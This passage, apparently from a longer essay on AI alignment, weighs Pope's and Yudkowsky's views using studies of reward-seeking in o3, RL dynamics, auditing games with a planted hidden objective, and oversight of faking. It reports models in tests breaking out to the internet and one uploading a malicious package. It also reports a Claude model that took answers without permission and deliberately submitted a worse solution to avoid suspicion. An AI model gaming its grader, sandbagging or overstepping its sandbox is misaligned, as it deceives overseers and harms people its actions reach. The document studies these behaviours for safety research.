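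Pope's 99 percent applies to each trained model, not to each use. If 100 developers each train a model with his method and the failures are independent, there is the same 63 percent chance that at least one model ends up with bad values. A capable model with bad values could then do the searching itself.

The two sides agree on that last point. A critic told Pope that the opponent to worry about is the trained AI, which can reason in response, and Pope answered that a misaligned AI would call for a security mindset. The critic agreed that training isn't trying to trick anyone. Pope and Yudkowsky both want to avoid building a hostile AI, but they disagree about how easily developers could build one by accident. The critic thought that most choices of reward and training data would produce a misaligned AI, so developers need a security mindset when they make those choices. Pope thought that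 large models usually generalise sensibly from limited guidance because they have already learned a great deal from text.

### Models that aim at the grader

Researchers obtained better evidence on this disagreement in 2026. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often automatic, scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model could learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Both usually produce the same answers, so developers can't tell them apart by watching ordinary training.

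Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained a second copy of each on documents that reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a coding task.

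| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On average across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence also grew during training. When the documents set users against developers instead, the results changed comparatively little during training.

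These results favour Yudkowsky. The developers trained for good work but got a model that partly pursues what its grader rewards. Pope had said that realistic agents don't simply seek to maximise reward, and the late version of o3 came closer to doing so than he expected. However, it kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, so it did not avoid honesty as such. The figures also come from a model without safety training, so they don't describe the o3 that the public used.

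Reward-seeking makes it harder to know whether a method works 99 percent of the time. If a model behaves well because it expects a grader, its failure rate in tests is a poor guide to how it will behave when it doesn't expect one. Højmark and colleagues conveyed the grader's preferences through training documents rather than in a prompt, because a model may recognise such a prompt as a test. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognised the prompt as a test and wrote its code in the style the user preferred.

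### Why training might spread reward-seeking

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an idea from population genetics to predict which behaviours training will spread. For each batch of training,

Δθ = κη × π × Ā,

where Δθ is the change in the strength of a behaviour, π is how common the behaviour already is, Ā is its average advantage in reward, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. With a related equation, and a constant fitted on a single run, Beam's developers predicted reward gains across 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. They used such predictions to get rid of habits like unnecessary formatting.

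The same reasoning suggests why reward-seeking might spread. Suppose training is split equally among 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced in 1 percent of training, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all of it. If both earn the same advantage when they work, the habit initially gets twice the total reinforcement even if it starts out 50 times rarer than the trick. *Physics of RL* found this pattern in a toy model, where enough variety in training could make up for a behavior being very rare at the start.

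Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common. Arguments about how traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and measurements would let researchers compare and test those arguments.

This work supports Pope's view of training as a regular, non-adversarial process that developers might learn to predict and correct. It also gives Yudkowsky a mechanism by which training could accidentally produce a model with the wrong aim. The formula requires a measure of how common a hidden motive is, which developers can't get as easily as they can count unnecessary headings in a model's answers.

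### Recklessness without concealment

The four break-ins that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 are evidence of how models behave when they find an opening. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

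The models used an opening that nobody had meant to leave, which supports Yudkowsky's first premise. They didn't try to hide what they had done, as an adversary would have, and this favours Pope. But models do sometimes hide things. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic on a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Developers therefore have good reason to design tests that would work against an opponent, even if they doubt that today's models have long-term plans.

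### Ideas that never meet a clean attack

Cryptographers learned to design ciphers largely by breaking them. Alignment researchers can learn the same way only if they can tell when a proposal has failed.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer, doubts that philosophical ideas can usually be broken as cleanly as cryptographic ones. In *Please, Don’t Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025), he recalls an internship at a software company where an employee in another department had invented a generator of random-looking numbers. Dai had no experience attacking generators, but he quickly broke this one, and the inventor switched to an established method. Dai calls this a clean attack. A critic of a philosophical idea can usually show only that it has a strange consequence, which a determined supporter can accept. Philosophy also has no standard library to fall back on.

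AI developers may rely on philosophy without noticing. Metaethics is the study of what values are, and whether some moral claims are true whatever people think. Dai argues that if some are, an AI should look for those truths, and aligning it with human values would be pointless. But building an AI to look for them could be disastrous if there are none. He recommends designs that would have acceptable results under every plausible view of metaethics. If developers can't find such a design, he wants them to make that clear to company boards, governments and the public, and he suggests supporting a pause in AI development.

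Some readers objected that telling researchers not to invent their own theories would prevent progress. Dai had already explained that he was warning against deploying unreviewed ideas, not against thinking of them. Another reader asked what the analogy was, since no theory in metaethics has survived scrutiny the way good ciphers have. Dai answered that people in both fields tend to be overconfident. Another proposed replacing philosophy with the evolutionary study of moral feelings, but conceded that testing hypotheses about human evolution is slow and expensive.

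Dai sensibly prefers designs that don't depend on a disputed theory, and developers can already partly follow this approach. For example, people who disagree about the nature of morality can still agree on whether an email agent did something that wasn't on its list of permitted actions.

Pope had made a similar observation about clean attacks two years earlier. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building an AI that would learn to recognise human happiness in faces and voices and then try to increase it. Yudkowsky objected that it might fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. Pope doubted Hibbard's plan too, but noted that the objection depends on contested beliefs about what reinforcement learning produces. In his second example, someone built a small system whose training produced a self-reinforcing flaw. Another researcher got very different results after increasing the number of dimensions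 from 16 to 1,000, and people still disagreed about what the results meant for real models.

Pope concluded that success at breaking proposals can't show who the experts are in alignment the way it does in cryptography, and he remained optimistic. Dai uses much the same facts to explain his pessimism. The facts alone support neither view, because if researchers can't tell which ideas are broken, both optimists and pessimists should be less sure.

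Arbital's remedy is to state proposals formally. Hay's objection to AIXI was decisive because Hutter had defined AIXI exactly and couldn't reply that he had meant something else. The error in the debate theorem was similarly clear once someone found it. Trained models don't come with exact definitions, so researchers need another way to know the right answer before they start.

### Planting a flaw for others to find

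In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a flaw in a language model so that there would be a known right answer to find. They trained the model to have a hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models, which score AI answers. They used invented documents to teach it about 52 such errors, including that reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit most of them. The model also exploited others that it had only read about.

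Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three could examine its parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and did not find it. This exercise, called an auditing game, resembles the public contests in which cryptographers attack each other's designs, in that everyone can agree afterwards on who succeeded. Four teams and one model are too few to show how well auditors would do in general.

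The value of a clean audit depends on how often auditors would find a real problem. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has a hidden objective. If auditors would find such an objective 75 percent of the time, a clean audit lowers the chance to about 3 percent. Objectives that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones. If auditors would catch just 25 percent of them, a clean audit lowers the chance only to about 8 percent. Auditing games measure how often auditors find planted objectives, and nobody has a good measure for accidental ones.

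A model may also recognise an audit and behave better. As with the assumptions behind debate, most of the confidence in one model does not carry over to its successor, although auditors can reuse their skills and tools in later auditing games.

### Failures that people can see and survive

Breaking a candidate cipher in a contest hurts nobody. Some researchers who are less worried than Yudkowsky expect AI to fail in small ways first, which would show developers the dangers they had overlooked. GPT-4o's flattery and the break-ins during tests fit this expectation. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for failures that come without such warnings.

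Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, distinguishes safe inputs from dangerous ones, where an AI that went rogue could succeed. Developers can make mistakes on safe inputs and try again. His plan is to get an AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, make sure it isn't faking, and study how its behaviour carries over to dangerous inputs. Checking for faking calls for a security mindset, because the model may be trying to mislead the people who test it. If developers can rule that out, the remaining work is much closer to the ordinary science Pope has in mind.

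Developers can't learn from even survivable failures if nobody sees them, and repairing the flaws that tests reveal can make the remaining ones easier to miss. Suppose a model has 100 flaws and tests reveal 90. If developers fix all 90, the model will pass every test but still have 10 flaws.

### Is there enough time?

The knapsack system lasted four years before Shamir announced his attack, and SIKE's basic design lasted eleven. Alignment researchers may not have that long. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent AI debate, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). He worries that models earn rewards in training for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. His timeline is one expert's judgement, but Højmark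 and colleagues have measured a tendency towards this kind of gaming.

AI might speed up the search for flaws. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Three years at that pace would be ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase. AI systems have already attacked mathematical assumptions in ways that people had missed for decades. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI auditor playing the auditing game had found the planted objective in 13 percent of its attempts, and in 42 percent when it combined the results of many investigations.

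Faster auditing gains time only if it improves more quickly than the models being audited, and developers use the same AI to build those models. AI also does research best where people or computers can check the result. They can check a proof, or whether an audit found a planted flaw, but they can't check answers to Dai's philosophical questions this way. A reward-seeking AI working on those questions would produce whatever answers looked right to its grader, and the grader might not be able to tell whether they were right.
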